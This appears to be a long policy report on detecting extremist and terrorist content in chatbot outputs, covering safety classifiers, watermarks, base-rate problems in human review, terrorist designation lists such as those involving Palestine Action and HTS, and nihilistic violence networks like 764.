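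In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models built for this task. The larger one runs on a single high-end chip, according to its model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, so a platform with modest resources could use it without sending its users' texts to another company. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the larger model an accuracy of 46.3% on an internal test. This understates its accuracy on any single policy, because it had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. A model with an independent 86% chance of being right on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time. On two simpler moderation tests, the larger model's F1 was 82.9% and 79.3%.

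These figures combine many kinds of harm, so they do not show how well the model recognises extremism. OpenAI also tested it in 14 languages, but on general knowledge questions in chat, which is a different task from classification. The company acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better, and that reasoning through a policy is slow and expensive, which makes it hard to apply to everything on a platform. In its own similar system, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content to examine.

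Nikolaev and Mattheis ran a more direct test on extremism, giving four models 200,000 English documents from Dolma, an open collection of training text, along with three definitions of extremism. The British government defines it as promoting an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy rights or democracy, or to help others do so. The researcher J.M. Berger defines it as the belief that one's own group cannot succeed without hostile action against another. Alex Schmid, a terrorism scholar, lists traits such as fanaticism and a preference for violence over persuasion. The table shows how many documents each model flagged.

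| Model | Berger's definition | Schmid's definition | British government's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 1,356 | 1,058 | 587 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 373 | 680 | 519 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 367 | 329 | 315 |
| Gemma 4 | 301 | 205 | 195 |

The wording of the policy affected how many documents were flagged, but the choice of model could matter more. With Berger's definition, Llama flagged more than four times as many documents as Gemma. Llama also flagged fewer documents when asked whether a text met *any* of the three definitions than when given Berger's alone, which is inconsistent because any text that meets Berger's definition meets at least one of the three.

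Nikolaev and Mattheis then had a second model, GPT-4o mini, recheck the documents Gemma had flagged. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, read 30 that GPT-4o mini had confirmed and found extremist narratives in only 10, even though both models had agreed on all of them. Those 10 were five of the ten chosen with the British definition, three of the ten chosen with Schmid's and two of the ten chosen with Berger's. Of the other 20, six were hate speech without an extremist narrative and four were news reports. The sample is small, and many of the 20 were unpleasant enough that a company might want to see them anyway. None of the 30 contained jihadist narratives, so the exercise did not measure accuracy on those.

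More detailed rules seem to help models classify posts. When Majumdar and colleagues added specific instructions and exceptions to Bluesky's short label descriptions, models flagged roughly half as many random posts and their F1 rose by up to 25%. With the complete policy, the best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. None of the four leading models they compared flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified news outlets, universities, charities and similar bodies, though few such posts are likely to resemble propaganda. Showing models earlier moderation decisions instead of rules worked about as well but cost roughly three times as much with the commercial models.

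Some safety models will not follow a new policy. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to recognise a fixed set of harms, scored 0.14 on the random posts, against 0.44 for the general model it was built from. Supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. A company with its own definition of extremism therefore needs to check that a model applies that definition rather than the categories it learned in training.

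### Watermarks and records of origin

Some methods try to identify where a text came from. In one common design for a text watermark, each time the model chooses a word, the provider's software uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary in half, then makes the words in one half slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can count how many words came from the favoured halves. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would come from them by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 is more than five standard deviations above that and almost certainly carries the watermark. The same share in a 20-word answer, 14 words, would be less than two standard deviations above chance, which is weak evidence.

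Rewriting or translating a text weakens its watermark, and people who run an open-weight model can usually turn watermarking off. Without a watermark, a company has to guess from style whether AI wrote the text. *DetectRL-X* (2026), which tested style-based detectors in several languages, reports scores from zero to almost 100% depending on the detector and the language.

A provenance record is a signed statement, attached to a file, about the tool that made the file. It can stay with a PDF but is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a post. A provider could also use stored hashes to recognise its own text, as it could for its images, but they would match only close copies.

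Detecting that a text is AI-generated does not reveal what it means. A chatbot's watermark is the same on a wedding speech as on a eulogy for a suicide bomber, and a manifesto that a person wrote unaided has no watermark. Proof of origin is useful once someone has judged the content. A platform that finds a generated recruitment text could tell the AI provider, which might trace the account behind it, and monitors could count AI-written propaganda with more confidence than the label "presumably AI-made" allows. Proof of origin adds almost nothing when a provider monitors its own service, because the provider already knows that its model wrote the output.

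### Rare events and human review

Every automatic method struggles when prohibited texts are very rare. For example, a chatbot might have 100 million conversations in some period, 1,000 of them prohibited. A classifier might detect 95% of the prohibited conversations and wrongly flag 0.1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 99,999 | 99,899,001 | 99,999,000 |
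| Total | 100,949 | 99,899,051 | 100,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 100,949 flags are correct, or 0.94%, so a reviewer would read more than a hundred permitted conversations for each prohibited one. Most flags are wrong even though the classifier labels about 99.9% of all conversations correctly, because permitted conversations outnumber prohibited ones by about 100,000 to one. At that ratio, even a tiny error rate on permitted conversations produces far more false flags than true ones. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

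The Bluesky study shows the same effect with real posts. When Gemini 3.5 examined posts that Bluesky had already labelled, 84% of which broke the rules, 88% of its flags were correct. On random posts, of which 2.7% broke the rules, only 55% of its flags were correct. This implies that Gemini wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the harmless random posts, 15 times the 0.1% assumed in the illustration. The estimate is imprecise because the random sample contained only 27 violations. A narrow rule against terrorism might also produce fewer false alarms than Bluesky's broad rules, but 0.1% is still not a pessimistic assumption.

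At two minutes per flag, reviewers in the illustration would need nearly 3,400 hours to clear the queue, and they would read about 100,000 private conversations that broke no rule. Someone researching an attack or writing a novel about one would be more likely to be wrongly flagged than someone asking for a recipe. Tech Against Terrorism Europe's *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online* warns that enforcement by machines alone could fall disproportionately on marginalised groups and activists, and calls for human oversight. At these rates, automatically suspending every flagged account would punish about 105 innocent users for each guilty one, if each conversation came from a different user.

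How much a second check can shrink the queue depends on how often it repeats the first check's mistakes. Suppose another model with the same error rates rereads every flagged conversation. If its errors were independent of the first model's, about 900 prohibited and 100 permitted conversations would remain, and 90% of the flags would be right. In practice, models tend to misclassify the same texts. If the second model wrongly confirmed 10% of the false flags, about 10,000 false flags would remain, and only 8% of all remaining flags would be right. The 30 documents that Mattheis read suggest that shared errors are common.

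A company can also raise the threshold for a flag and accept more misses. On the random posts, for example, all of the flags from Bluesky's existing system were right, but it found only 12% of the violations. A chatbot provider can also attach different consequences to different scores. A user who is wrongly refused an answer can rephrase the request, so a provider may tolerate more errors in refusing answers than in closing accounts or letting a stranger read the conversation.

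Measuring what a system misses is harder still. In the illustration, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain an average of 0.1 prohibited conversations, so reviewing all of them would reveal almost nothing about the detection rate. Nikolaev and Mattheis gave up on estimating missed documents for much the same reason. A provider can plant test conversations and count how many its classifier catches, but the result depends on how closely the tests resemble what extremists ask.

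## Lists of designated terrorist organisations

A company that gives a safety model a written policy still has to decide which groups the policy covers. It can take the names from designation lists, but a chatbot's output is not produced by a listed group, so an AI provider has to assess how the output relates to one.

### How a group gets onto a list

Platforms have relied most on the UN's 1267 list, named after the 1999 Security Council resolution that established it. It covers only Islamic State, al-Qaeda and their associates, so it excludes violent groups with no ties to either. Under the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023), any UN member state can propose a name by submitting its evidence. The name is added unless a member of the committee, which includes all 15 Council members, objects within ten working days. A member that wants more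 time can put the proposal on hold, usually for up to six months, after which the name is added unless a member has objected. The committee does not require a criminal charge or conviction because it regards sanctions as preventive.

Once the committee lists a group, every UN member must freeze its assets, stop its members from travelling and keep arms from it. These measures don't ban speech. They come closest in a clause that extends the asset freeze to resources used for internet hosting and related services. Someone with no ties to al-Qaeda who wrote a poem praising it would not breach the sanctions, but a company that knowingly sold the group a server would, and one that sold it a chatbot subscription might.

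National lists cover more groups, and most have stronger effects.

| List | Who decides | Test | Main legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN 1267 list | Security Council committee, by consensus | Association with Islamic State or al-Qaeda | Asset freeze, travel ban, arms embargo |
| US foreign terrorist organisations | Secretary of State, after notifying Congress | A foreign group that engages in terrorism, or has the capability and intent to, and threatens US nationals or security | Knowingly giving the group "material support" is a crime |
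| UK proscribed organisations | Home Secretary, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament | The minister believes the group is "concerned in terrorism" | Belonging to the group or inviting support for it is a crime |
| Canadian listed entities | Cabinet, on a minister's recommendation | Reasonable grounds to believe the group knowingly took part in or facilitated terrorism | Asset freeze; knowingly contributing to the group's activities can be a crime, but membership alone is not |
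| EU terrorist list | Member governments, unanimously | An earlier decision against the group by a competent national authority | Asset freeze and a ban on providing funds |

British law restricts speech the most. As the Court of Appeal explained in *Ammori v SSHD* (2026), a person can commit an offence by expressing an opinion supportive of a banned group while reckless about whether the audience will be encouraged to support it. The maximum sentence is 14 years. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that Congress could forbid training a listed group even in peaceful methods, such as petitioning the UN, but that the law did not cover independent advocacy. An American can therefore publish an essay praising Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and political party, while someone who published the same essay in London could go to prison.

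### How platforms use the lists

The companies that built the hash-sharing database had no agreed definition of terrorism, so at first they accepted a hash only if a member had removed the file as terrorist content and a UN-listed entity had produced it. In July 2021, GIFCT reported that about 93% of the hashes had labels tied to the UN list. The rest came from three attacks that the perpetrators had filmed.

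GIFCT's documents differ on which UN list this was. The 2021 report names the Consolidated List, which combines all the UN's sanctions lists, while the report for 2025 names the 1267 list. The difference matters because GIFCT counted Taliban material among the database's contents, and the UN moved the Taliban from the 1267 list to a separate one in 2011. GIFCT no longer follows any single government's list and now also accepts content under behavioural labels.

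Meta keeps its own list of dangerous organisations and individuals, which had two tiers under the policy in force in 2025. Tier 1 covered hate groups, large criminal organisations and terrorist groups, including every group or person that the United States designates as a foreign terrorist organisation or a Specially Designated Global Terrorist (a separate American sanctions category). Meta removed posts that glorified, supported or represented a Tier 1 entity, as well as posts that mentioned one without a clear purpose. Tier 2 covered armed groups that fight states without deliberately targeting civilians, along with groups that advocate or prepare for violence, and its rules were somewhat narrower. Because Tier 1 follows American designations, a new designation by the United States can change what users in other countries, such as Lebanon or Mexico, may post.

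Meta does not publish its list of banned groups and individuals. In 2021 The Intercept, an American news site, published a leaked copy with more than 4,000 entries. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, had already urged it to release the list. Meta declined, arguing that publication could endanger its staff and help banned groups evade the rules.

### Four relations between an output and a listed group

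An AI provider can use one part of this system unchanged by checking the names of paying customers against sanctions lists, as banks do. But a free account may require only an email address, and a fighter for a listed group is unlikely to register in the group's name, so for most conversations the provider has to look at the output.

An output can relate to a listed group in four main ways:

| Relation | Example of a request | What the provider needs to judge |
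|---|---|---|
| Imitating the group's official media | A news bulletin with the layout and emblem of the group's newsletter | Whether readers could take it for the group's own work |
| Speaking in the group's name | A statement in which the group comments on an election | Whether the text would pass as a real statement outside the chat |
| Recruiting or raising money for the group | A message inviting readers to join or donate | Whether the text would serve that purpose if someone posted it |
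| Merely mentioning the group | A paragraph on when the group began and who led it | Whether the group is only the subject |

For AI outputs, the nearest equivalent to asking who produced a file is asking whether the output imitates a group's material, since a convincing imitation can work as propaganda even if nobody in the group helped make it. But lists contain little of what a provider needs to recognise an imitation. The UN's entry for al-Nusrah Front, a Syrian group once affiliated with al-Qaeda, gives dozens of alternative names and spellings but does not describe the group's logo, magazines or songs. A provider would have to compile that information itself or get it from specialists.

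Text written in a group's name is riskier when it can be used on its own. If a novelist asks for a chapter in which a fictional commander addresses his men, the narrator and other characters help make clear that it is fiction. The commander's speech alone, attributed to a real group and ready to post, could circulate as genuine. A false claim of responsibility just after an attack would be particularly harmful.

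The list is most useful for moderating recruitment and fundraising content, because the organisation's name alone can determine whether that content is acceptable. An appeal for donations to the families of fallen members is ordinary if it comes from a veterans' association, but could be a crime if the members belonged to Islamic State. A classifier that checked only for violence, praise or hatred could miss the criminal appeal, which might contain none of them.

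Naming a listed group shouldn't count against a request by itself. Students and journalists often name these groups, as do refugees describing whom they fled. A simple search for names would flag all of them, along with many people who had no terrorist group in mind. The Base, for example, is a neo-Nazi group that Britain and Canada have listed, but its name is also an everyday English phrase.

One request can involve several of the four relations. A recruitment poster in a group's house style both imitates the group and recruits for it, and a provider would sensibly apply the stricter rule. Praise in the user's own voice does not fit neatly into any of the four. Publishing it may be an offence in Britain but is usually protected speech in the United States, so a provider needs a separate rule for praise.

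### One group in two countries

Palestine Action is a British group that damaged the premises of arms companies and their suppliers, chiefly Elbit Systems, an Israeli manufacturer. In June 2025 its activists broke into an air force base and sprayed paint on two military aircraft. The Home Secretary confirmed the same day that she would proscribe (ban) the group. The ban took effect on 5 July, after votes in both Houses of Parliament. According to the Court of Appeal, officials had told her that they knew of no earlier group banned for serious damage to property.

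British law counts serious damage to property as terrorism if it is meant to influence the government or intimidate the public for a political cause. Huda Ammori, a co-founder of Palestine Action, did not dispute in court that the group met this test, but argued that the ban was disproportionate. Her barrister told the Supreme Court that officials had assessed only three of the group's 385 actions over five years as terrorism, as reported in The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026).

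The courts have disagreed about whether that was enough. In February 2026, the High Court held the ban unlawful in *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), partly because ordinary criminal law could deal with the group's offences. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in June, giving more weight to the growing seriousness of the group's actions, its secret cells and the Home Secretary's judgement of future risk. The Supreme Court heard the case on 4 and 5 November and has yet to rule. Police had arrested more than 3,000 people between the ban and that hearing.

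Suppose two people, one in Belfast and one in Dublin, ask a chatbot to write a post urging readers to support Palestine Action. If the user in Belfast published the post, they could be committing the offence of inviting support for a proscribed organisation. Ireland has not banned the group, so for the user in Dublin the post would be ordinary campaigning.

The provider could refuse both requests, but following every country's list would lead to absurd results, since Russia's register of terrorists and extremists includes Meta. It could instead apply the law of the place where each user appears to be. This would reflect the difference between the two countries, but it requires location data, and users can hide their location with a virtual private network. The provider could also choose a few lists and apply them everywhere. This is simple to explain, but users in Dublin would lose lawful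 help if the British list were one of them.

A request's relation to the group matters as much as the user's location. Both users should be able to get a summary of the litigation, which only mentions Palestine Action, and help with a leaflet against Elbit. The Court of Appeal's press summary, *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), notes that the ban does not prevent demonstrations against the company or peaceful protest for the Palestinian cause. The court did accept that the ban would have a "chilling effect" on people who feared that others might mistake such protest for support for the group. A cautious provider could add to this effect by refusing anything that resembled Palestine Action's politics.

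A model that learns the law from news reports could also get this case wrong. After the High Court's decision, many articles correctly reported that judges had found the ban unlawful, but the ban stayed in force while the government appealed. A model that told a user in March 2026 that it was legal to support the group would have been wrong, and the user could have been arrested for acting on its answer.

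### When a listing changes

Governments have also removed a major group from their lists. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), which grew out of al-Nusrah Front, led the offensive that overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024, and its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president. The United States took HTS off its list of foreign terrorist organisations in July 2025, and Britain lifted its ban in October. In November the Security Council removed al-Sharaa and his interior minister from the UN list by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2799 (2025), Removing Syria’s Transitional President, Interior Minister* (2025). HTS stayed on that list for almost four more months, until 27 February 2026.

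The United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2026) reproduces the deleted entry, which still described the group as aligned with al-Qaeda and carrying out terrorist operations. A model's training data could contain years of similar descriptions, so the model may classify al-Sharaa as a terrorist leader and refuse to draft a welcome speech for him. Retraining a model after every change would be slow and expensive, so it makes more sense for a provider to keep the current list outside the model and supply the relevant entries when a request names a group. People who have downloaded an open-weight model would have to do this themselves.

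Old propaganda remains harmful after the group that produced it is removed from a list. A platform can still remove an al-Nusrah execution video because it shows an execution. A provider may also want to refuse to generate a new recruitment poster in the style the group used in 2014, even though it could reasonably help with a speech for today's Syrian government. To distinguish these requests, the provider needs to know when a group was listed and whether it still is.

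New listings can change the kind of group a list covers. In February 2025 the United States designated eight Latin American criminal organisations as foreign terrorist organisations, including the Sinaloa Cartel and the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. Canada listed seven of the eight on the same day. American officials later added gangs in Haiti and Ecuador. The cartels kill and intimidate mainly for profit, though on a scale that few terrorist groups match. Britain's definition of terrorism requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, which a drug cartel is unlikely to have. The UN's 1267 list could include a cartel only if it supported Islamic State or al-Qaeda.

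The designation's effect on a model depends on how the model uses the American list. Mexican musicians have long written *narcocorridos*, ballads about drug traffickers. Under a rule against glorifying US-designated terrorists, the designation alone would have turned a request for a song about a Sinaloa boss into a terrorism case. Helping to move the cartel's money was already objectionable, and the designation adds another legal reason to refuse. The change probably meant less for Meta, whose strictest tier already included major criminal organisations.

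### Missing groups and groups that govern

The UN list's scope excludes almost all of the violent far right. A provider that relied on it alone might refuse to imitate an Islamic State newsletter but produce one for a neo-Nazi group. In 2021 Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy, assessed GIFCT's effects on human rights. GIFCT reported that many of the people consulted saw the hash database's narrow scope as part of a wider bias in counterterrorism, which they thought focused too much on Islamist extremism and too little on white supremacists.

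National lists only partly correct this. The American list of foreign terrorist organisations excludes domestic groups by definition. The United States did not designate a white supremacist group until 2020, when it listed the Russian Imperial Movement under a separate sanctions programme. Canada listed the Proud Boys, a far-right group founded in the United States, in 2021, but the United States has not. The leaked copy of Meta's list drew similar complaints. Middle Eastern and South Asian names dominated its terrorism category, while right-wing American militias were mostly in what was then a third, more lenient tier.

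The imbalance also affects users who have nothing to do with terrorism. A filter built from these lists would contain many more names from Muslim societies than from Western ones, so people who discuss politics in Arabic or Urdu would trigger it more often, even if it treated every name alike. A provider could add far-right groups to reduce the number of missed outputs, but the filter would still flag these users by mistake. To reduce those errors, the provider would have to stop treating the mention of a listed name as a warning sign.

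Some listed groups also govern or hold seats in parliament. The Taliban rule Afghanistan. Hezbollah has members in Lebanon's parliament. Britain and the United States list the whole organisation, but the EU lists only its military wing. The United States has designated Iran's Revolutionary Guards, in which some Iranian men have had to serve as conscripts. An Afghan teacher may need help with a letter to the education ministry, and a former conscript may have to describe his service on a visa form, without either of them recruiting for or impersonating anyone.

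Writing a press release about fuel prices for a Hezbollah member of parliament is a harder case, because the text would be innocuous but issued in the group's name. An American provider might refuse if it knew it was working for Hezbollah, since American law treats many services to a listed group as material support. It would have less reason to refuse a Lebanese journalist who wanted the politician's last speech translated. A provider that used the EU's distinction between the party and its military wing could reach a different answer on the press release, but it would have to decide which of the two the politician spoke for.

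### Whether a provider should use lists

The best argument for lists is that they limit what a company can decide. A provider without one has to choose which political movements count as terrorist, and commercial pressure or its staff's opinions may influence that choice. A published list lets users see in advance which groups are subject to special rules, and they can cite it when they think the company has made a mistake. Governments also have intelligence and expert advice that most companies lack, and in Britain, at least, the government has to defend its decisions in court.

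These advantages are smaller in practice than they sound. Parliament voted on Palestine Action in a single order that also banned the Russian Imperial Movement and Maniac Murder Cult, a neo-Nazi network, so members could not reject one ban without rejecting all three. The Court of Appeal held that the Home Secretary had no duty to consult a group before banning it. In *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, Green (2026) objects that broad ministerial powers now accompany an already broad law. A company also has considerable discretion over which governments' lists to follow, and if it keeps its own list secret, as Meta does, users gain little predictability.

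The case for using lists is strongest when an output's effect depends on which group it concerns, as in recruitment, fundraising and imitation of a group's official media. In these cases, a provider can name the lists it follows, state where each applies and record when an entry changes, without restricting ordinary discussion of the groups. However, even a perfectly maintained list of organisations would not cover an attacker who acted without belonging to one.

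## Violence without an organisation or a settled ideology

On 16 December 2024, 15-year-old Natalie Rupnow killed two people and injured six at a Christian school in Madison, Wisconsin, before killing herself. Five weeks later, Solomon Henderson killed one student and wounded another at a Nashville high school, then killed himself. *True Crime Community* (Smith, Cadenhead and Broekaert, 2026) reports that Henderson idolised Rupnow in his journals and was delighted that one of her X accounts had followed him. Both left manifestos that mixed white supremacy, antisemitism and a fascination with mass shooters, according to *True Crime Community (TCC)*, a guide from ADL, an American organisation that monitors antisemitism.

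### Fans, blackmailers and lone attackers

Both attackers had taken part in the True Crime Community, an online fandom devoted to mass killers. The community has no formal hierarchy. ISD's *Beyond Extremism* (2026) describes fans who draw killers, research their lives and write stories about them, whatever the killers believed. They discuss the haircut of Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a Black church in 2015, more than his neo-Nazi views. Fans rarely urge anyone to commit violence, and many put "Does Not Condone" on their profiles.

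ISD's *How the true crime community generates its own killers*, updated in April 2026, links at least nine attacks and 16 disrupted plots since the start of 2024 to the true crime fandom. In December, ISD's research collection *Hybrid Extremism and Nihilistic Violence* added a report on a surge of school attacks across 15 countries that autumn. These counts show that some attackers were involved in the fandom, but not how many of them would have attacked without it.

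The 764 network grew in 2021 out of the Com, a set of online communities involved in hacking, extortion and swatting (making hoax emergency calls that send armed police to someone's home). Its members befriend children, obtain compromising material and use it to force them to produce sexual images or hurt themselves. Some of its groups admit newcomers only after an act of violence, vandalism or extortion. ISD cites a count of more than 200 arrests in 28 countries between 2020 and 2025.

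Other attackers have little or no connection to a community. Axel Rudakubana, who killed three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024, watched gore videos and was fascinated by genocide. Police have since arrested two young people who allegedly planned to copy him.

Governments have tried to fit some of this violence into their terrorist lists. *Escape The Void* (Sivignon, 2026) notes that Canada listed 764 and Maniac Murder Cult in December 2025. Canada was the first country to list 764. The United States had made no similar designation when *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), by the American counterterrorism research centre NCITE, reviewed the prosecutions. American courts have convicted members of 764 without one. A leader of the network pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to sexually exploit minors, according to ABC News' *Leader of extremist '764' network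 pleads guilty to sexually exploiting children* (2026), and another member had been sentenced to 77 years in prison that August. A listing helps an AI provider even less than it helps a prosecutor, because 764 is a constantly shifting set of chats and the next one may use another name.

### A disputed category

American officials introduced the term "nihilistic violent extremism" in a court filing in 2025. Clifford (2026), in *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing*, quotes the FBI's definition, which covers people who commit crimes to further political, social or religious goals that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a desire to make society collapse through indiscriminate chaos. ISD, by contrast, defines nihilistic violence as violence that stems from a misanthropic view of the world and has no ideological motive. A teenager who hurts people to gain status in a group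 chat fits ISD's definition but not the FBI's, because the teenager has no political, social or religious goal.

Clifford, a threat analyst at Recorded Future, thinks the category should be abandoned. He argues that people who believe nothing matters have no reason to pursue a political goal, and that the groups the FBI has placed in it have little in common except where they talk. Members of 764 mostly want sexual gratification and status among their peers. No Lives Matter and Maniac Murder Cult want society to collapse so that white supremacists can rule what is left, which makes them neo-Nazis of a familiar kind.

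ISD interprets some of the same evidence differently. It treats No Lives Matter as an affiliate of 764 and suspects that the group's manifestos are as much about branding as belief, since members rarely discuss ideology in private chats. Clifford points out that No Lives Matter publicly broke with 764 in 2024 over Satanism and paedophilia. They disagree partly about how far to trust what such groups publish. If a model classified texts by their wording, its results would in effect reflect Clifford's view.

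His best example is the shooting at the Islamic Center of San Diego on 18 May 2026. News reports tied it to nihilistic violent extremism, but the attackers' 75-page manifesto mentions nihilism only once, as something to fight. In it, they both call themselves neo-Nazi accelerationists, who want to hasten society's collapse through violence. A classifier for ordinary neo-Nazi propaganda should catch a text like that, which a classifier for despair could miss.

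The FBI's case numbers also suggest that the category is not clearly defined. According to the news agency IANS (2026), the FBI's deputy director told Congress in November 2026 that it had more than 1,474 pending cases, up about 85% that year. If he was measuring from January, the FBI began the year with about 800 cases. NCITE counted just over 350 investigations for December 2025. The two counts are presumably based on different definitions, and neither is a count of attacks.

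Clifford mainly fears that the category will cover ordinary crime, but it could also cover ordinary unhappiness. Landress (2026) argues in *Between Meme Culture and Warning Behaviour* that most disturbing or nihilistic posts are performance, and that treating them as threats is itself harmful. In his view, despair is a concern only when it comes with dehumanisation, indifference to harm or admiration for killers.

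ISD and Clifford disagree over the term, but both would treat 764 mainly as child abuse and extortion. An AI provider can do the same, because a message designed to blackmail a child breaks its child-safety rules whether or not anyone calls the sender an extremist.

### Four proposals applied to one poem

Admiration for killers is harder to classify. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a poem about a real school shooter, and the poem mourns him as a gentle boy whom everyone failed, calls the day of the attack his hour of glory and dwells on the clothes he wore. It mentions no group or cause and doesn't call for any action. Experts have proposed at least four ways of classifying such material, three of which GIFCT published together in 2021 when it was expanding its hash database.

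*A Taxonomy for the Classification of Post-Organisational Violent Extremist & Terrorist Content* (Davey, Comerford and colleagues, 2021) first classifies an item by its purpose. Instructional material explains how to do something, ideological material explains why the world is as it is, and inspirational material strengthens a violent extremist mindset. A reviewer then asks whether the item concerns violence and whether a group produced it, which gives 12 possible combinations. A long manifesto may serve all three purposes, so the reviewer chooses its main one.

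The researchers derived these categories from five collections, including over a million messages from 208 white supremacist channels on Telegram. The most common material there was inspirational, non-violent and unconnected to any group, such as memes, music and photographs of classical art with slogans. At the time, the rules of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube did not appear to cover non-violent material that didn't come from a group.

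Davey and colleagues concentrate on items whose creator meant, or seems to have meant, to inspire violent extremism, to avoid including innocent material. For example, the Christchurch attacker saved a stranger's video of the mosque to his phone, but the stranger had no such intent. If the poem passes this test, Davey and colleagues would probably class it as inspirational, violent and non-group. A platform can look for clues to intent in the rest of a poster's account, but a chatbot may have only the request.

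In their chapter of the same GIFCT report, Daniel Byman and Chris Meserole rank content by how severe and how certain the harm is:

| Tier | Content | Example | Does the reviewer need context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depicting or coordinating terrorist or extremist violence | A video of a beheading; an attack plan | Optional |
| 2 | Promoting or calling for such violence | Praise for a past attack; a group's branded bomb manual | Optional |
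| 3 | Promoting a terrorist or extremist ideology | A manifesto for a racially pure state that doesn't discuss violence | Required |
| 4 | Promoting hateful or dehumanising ideas | A claim that fearing all Muslims is rational | Required |

For the lower two tiers, the context has to include a clear link to a listed group or person. Even in the higher tiers, the reviewer sometimes needs to know who is speaking. Byman and Meserole give the example of a post calling for violence against a private individual, which counts as terrorist or violent extremist content if it comes from a violent group such as the Hammerskins, but not if it comes from the victim's aggrieved neighbour. Byman and Meserole therefore want GIFCT to build its own broader list, which would include dangerous individuals and draw on governments, companies, academics and civil society.

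The poem belongs in tier 2 if the shooting was terrorist or extremist. If the shooter had no political aim, he was an ordinary murderer under the definition of terrorism that Byman and Meserole use, and the poem falls outside the scheme. Two poems that differ only in the killer's name could therefore receive different grades because of what the killers believed, even though that difference hardly matters to the fandom. A list of individual attackers would settle more of these cases, but publishing one has a drawback, since Clifford has seen people tied to 764 boast of their new status as a terrorist threat.

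*Dynamic Matrix of Extremisms and Terrorism (DMET)* (Risius, Blasiak and colleagues, 2021) replaces the choice between terrorist and non-terrorist with four levels: partisanship, fringe, violent extremism and terrorism. Reviewers place a group or its content on this scale using cues about beliefs, behaviour, and relations within and between groups. Partisans campaign peacefully and mock their opponents. Fringe groups think themselves superior and denigrate others. Violent extremists systematically dehumanise their targets or support some violence against them, and terrorists endorse or commit physical violence to intimidate a wider population.

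Dehumanisation marks the step from fringe to violent extremism. It includes comparing people to insects or a disease, and sustained campaigns to present them as deserving collective punishment. The matrix also measures extremism as distance from what is normal in a region, which causes problems. Risius and colleagues cite a Ugandan minister who said that gay people were recruiting in schools and that those who committed "grave acts" would face the death penalty. These statements would count as violent extremism by default. Some co-authors would let a platform lower the grade where such views are mainstream, but the Australian Muslim Advocacy Network, which helped to write the paper, thinks platforms should avoid doing so.

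The poem glorifies violent acts, which the matrix treats as an indicator of its violent extremism level. But the matrix also requires an ideology, which can be right-wing, left-wing, religious, separatist or devoted to a single issue, and the poem has none. Adding a line that dismissed the victims as "NPCs", the background characters in a video game, might not resolve how to classify it. The test for dehumanisation mainly covers contempt towards a group with a protected characteristic, such as a religion, and this line would express contempt for people in general. Risius and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers still need to test the levels empirically.

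ISD's *Beyond Extremism* classifies the harms of nihilistic subcultures without using ideology. It sorts them into sexual offences, cyber harms and real-world violence, and treats psychological damage, radicalisation and desensitisation as common to all three. It compares these harms with the published rules of ten platforms as of November 2025. All ten banned child sexual abuse material, but only Instagram clearly covered swatting. ISD concludes that platforms mostly need to enforce and connect their existing rules, and don't necessarily need new ones.

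That conclusion is too generous for the poem. ISD's own comparison marks only X, Roblox and SoundCloud as clearly covering mass violence. Instagram banned content that glorifies violence against multiple victims, which would include the poem. Tumblr's rule applied to mass violence aimed at a protected group, so the poem might have been acceptable on the site where the fandom is most active. ISD's scheme at least classifies the poem as promotion of mass violence without anyone having to work out the killer's politics, but it doesn't rate how serious the poem is.

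An AI provider would do best to start with ISD's categories of harm, since applying them requires the least information about the author. It could use Davey and colleagues' category of instructional material to identify the most dangerous answers.

### GIFCT's behavioural labels

GIFCT followed part of this advice. By its own figures, about 92% of its hashes carried a behavioural label at the end of 2025. The table gives the definitions GIFCT published in 2021 and each label's share of the labelled hashes in 2025.

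| Label | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Glorification | Content that praises, condones or celebrates attacks after the fact | 75.62% |
| Graphic violence | Murder, rape, torture or serious injury of defenceless people | 16.02% |
| Recruitment and instruction | Material that seeks followers, guides them or teaches them to operate | 6.29% |
| Imminent credible threat | A public, specific and believable threat of violence against civilians or civilian infrastructure | 2.07% |

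Those shares reflect the images and videos that moderators find on platforms. People probably ask chatbots for a different mix of content. For instance, the former Boko Haram members Juelich interviewed mostly described uses that would be classed as instruction.

Instruction is the easiest label to apply to a model's output, because a working recipe for explosives is dangerous whoever wrote it and whatever the reader believes. On platforms, GIFCT worried that the label would catch lawful discussion of explosives, such as in forums on fireworks or military training. Byman and Meserole avoided this problem by covering only manuals that carry a group's branding. A chatbot's answer has no such branding, so the provider has to judge how much the answer would help someone to cause harm. Recruitment is harder to label, because a message that draws a lonely 13-year-old into a 764 chat may offer nothing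 but friendship, and a provider is more likely to recognise it as grooming.

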